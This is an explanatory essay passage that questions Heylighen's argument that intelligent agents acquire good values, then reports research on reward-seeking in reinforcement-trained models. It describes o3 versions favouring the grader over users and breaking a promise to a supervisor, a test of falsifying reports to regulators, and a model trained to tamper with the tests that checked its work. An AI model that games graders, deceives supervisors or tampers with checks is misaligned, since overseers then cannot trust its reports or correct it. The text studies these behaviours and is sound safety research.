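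He also argues that an intelligent agent needs values of this kind. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns, so there are roughly 30⁶⁰, or 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible games. No computer could examine them all, and the real world offers far more possibilities than chess. An agent therefore has to ignore nearly everything and focus on what is relevant, a difficulty known as the *frame problem*. People manage this because they have many partly conflicting values, each of which draws their attention to different things. Heylighen thinks that an agent with one rigid goal could not narrow its attention this way. To remove every obstacle to making paperclips, it would have to consider termites, rust, sunspots, burrowing rodents and countless other things.

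Language models avoid the frame problem by predicting which words would plausibly come next. Training on human writing gives them our values along with our knowledge. Heylighen says that if a model were asked to design a highly productive paperclip factory, its answer would never include using people as raw material, because hardly anything in its training text would make that answer plausible.

The argument from the frame problem shows that an agent needs *some* way of telling what is relevant, but what is relevant depends on the goal. AlphaZero can't examine 10⁸⁸ games either. It learned by playing which moves deserve attention, and the only goal it needed was winning. A paperclip maximiser could similarly learn to notice the price of steel and ignore the colour of the factory walls. Heylighen objects that such short cuts tend to work only for one type of problem. This is a fair point about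 chess, but an agent could learn short cuts for many types of problem and use them all for the same end. Like a human dictator, it could be dangerous without removing every obstacle.

Evolution also gives us no reason to expect intelligence to bring good values. Heylighen himself says that natural selection promotes selfishness and a drive for dominance. He does not fear AI, because it hasn't been through natural selection and people select it for being useful to them.

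His point about language models is stronger, since their training does teach them facts and values together. But human writing contains murder plots and swindles, so a model learns about bad ends as well as good ones. The harmful choices that Jaipersaud and Creager recorded show that we can't assume a model will rule out harmful plans as implausible. Developers also train a model further after it has learned to predict text, which can change what it aims at.

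### How training can change a model's aims

In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's answers. The developers hope the model will learn to do what they intend, but it may instead learn to do whatever it thinks the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied this possibility in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. An earlier experiment by other researchers shows how a system's aim can differ from the one its designers intended. They rewarded a game-playing program for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin.

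A model that seeks high scores is hard to detect because it behaves like a well-intentioned model as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy learned that the grader preferred a certain coding style and that users preferred the opposite style, while the other learned the reverse. If both copies then tended to write in the style they thought the grader preferred, the model was putting the grader's preferences above the users'. The researchers also tested conflicts between the grader and OpenAI's leadership, and between the grader and a fictional European law.

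They applied this test to four versions of OpenAI's model o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 kinds of coding task, later versions sided with the grader more strongly. The versions differed much less on conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leadership, so later versions had not simply become more responsive to the documents in general.

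The longer paper on the same experiments, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describes an honesty test. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could complete its task only by using it. The table shows how often each version of the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
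|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late version could therefore be very honest, but mostly when it thought honesty would earn a high score. In one example, it reasoned that breaking the promise would be "explicit deception" and did it anyway. A second test, in which models could falsify reports to regulators, gave similar results.

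Training a model to cheat had a related effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on programming tasks in a way that led it to tamper with the tests checking its work. On one feature of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for the original model and 86 for the cheating one. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the same kind of training raised the gap only from 2 points to 15.

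These results are some evidence against the idea that greater skill brings better aims, since the o3 run was meant to make the model more capable and also made it side more with its grader. But they don't show that its *final* ends changed. A model might want the grader's approval for its own sake, or only as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Højmark and colleagues don't try to distinguish these possibilities. Their evidence of a trend comes from a single training run of one family of models, mostly on short coding tasks, and the trend was weaker and less consistent on some of those tasks. Training a model on invented documents may also have changed more than its beliefs about the grader. And because the run included no safety training, we can't infer from the results how OpenAI's released models would behave.

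The experiment also suggests that some aims are much more likely than others. Højmark and colleagues expect further reinforcement learning to encourage pleasing the grader, because that strategy works in almost any training environment. If they are right, many AI systems trained this way could come to have similar aims. The systems would converge on seeking high scores because training rewards doing so, whether or not high scores are worth wanting.
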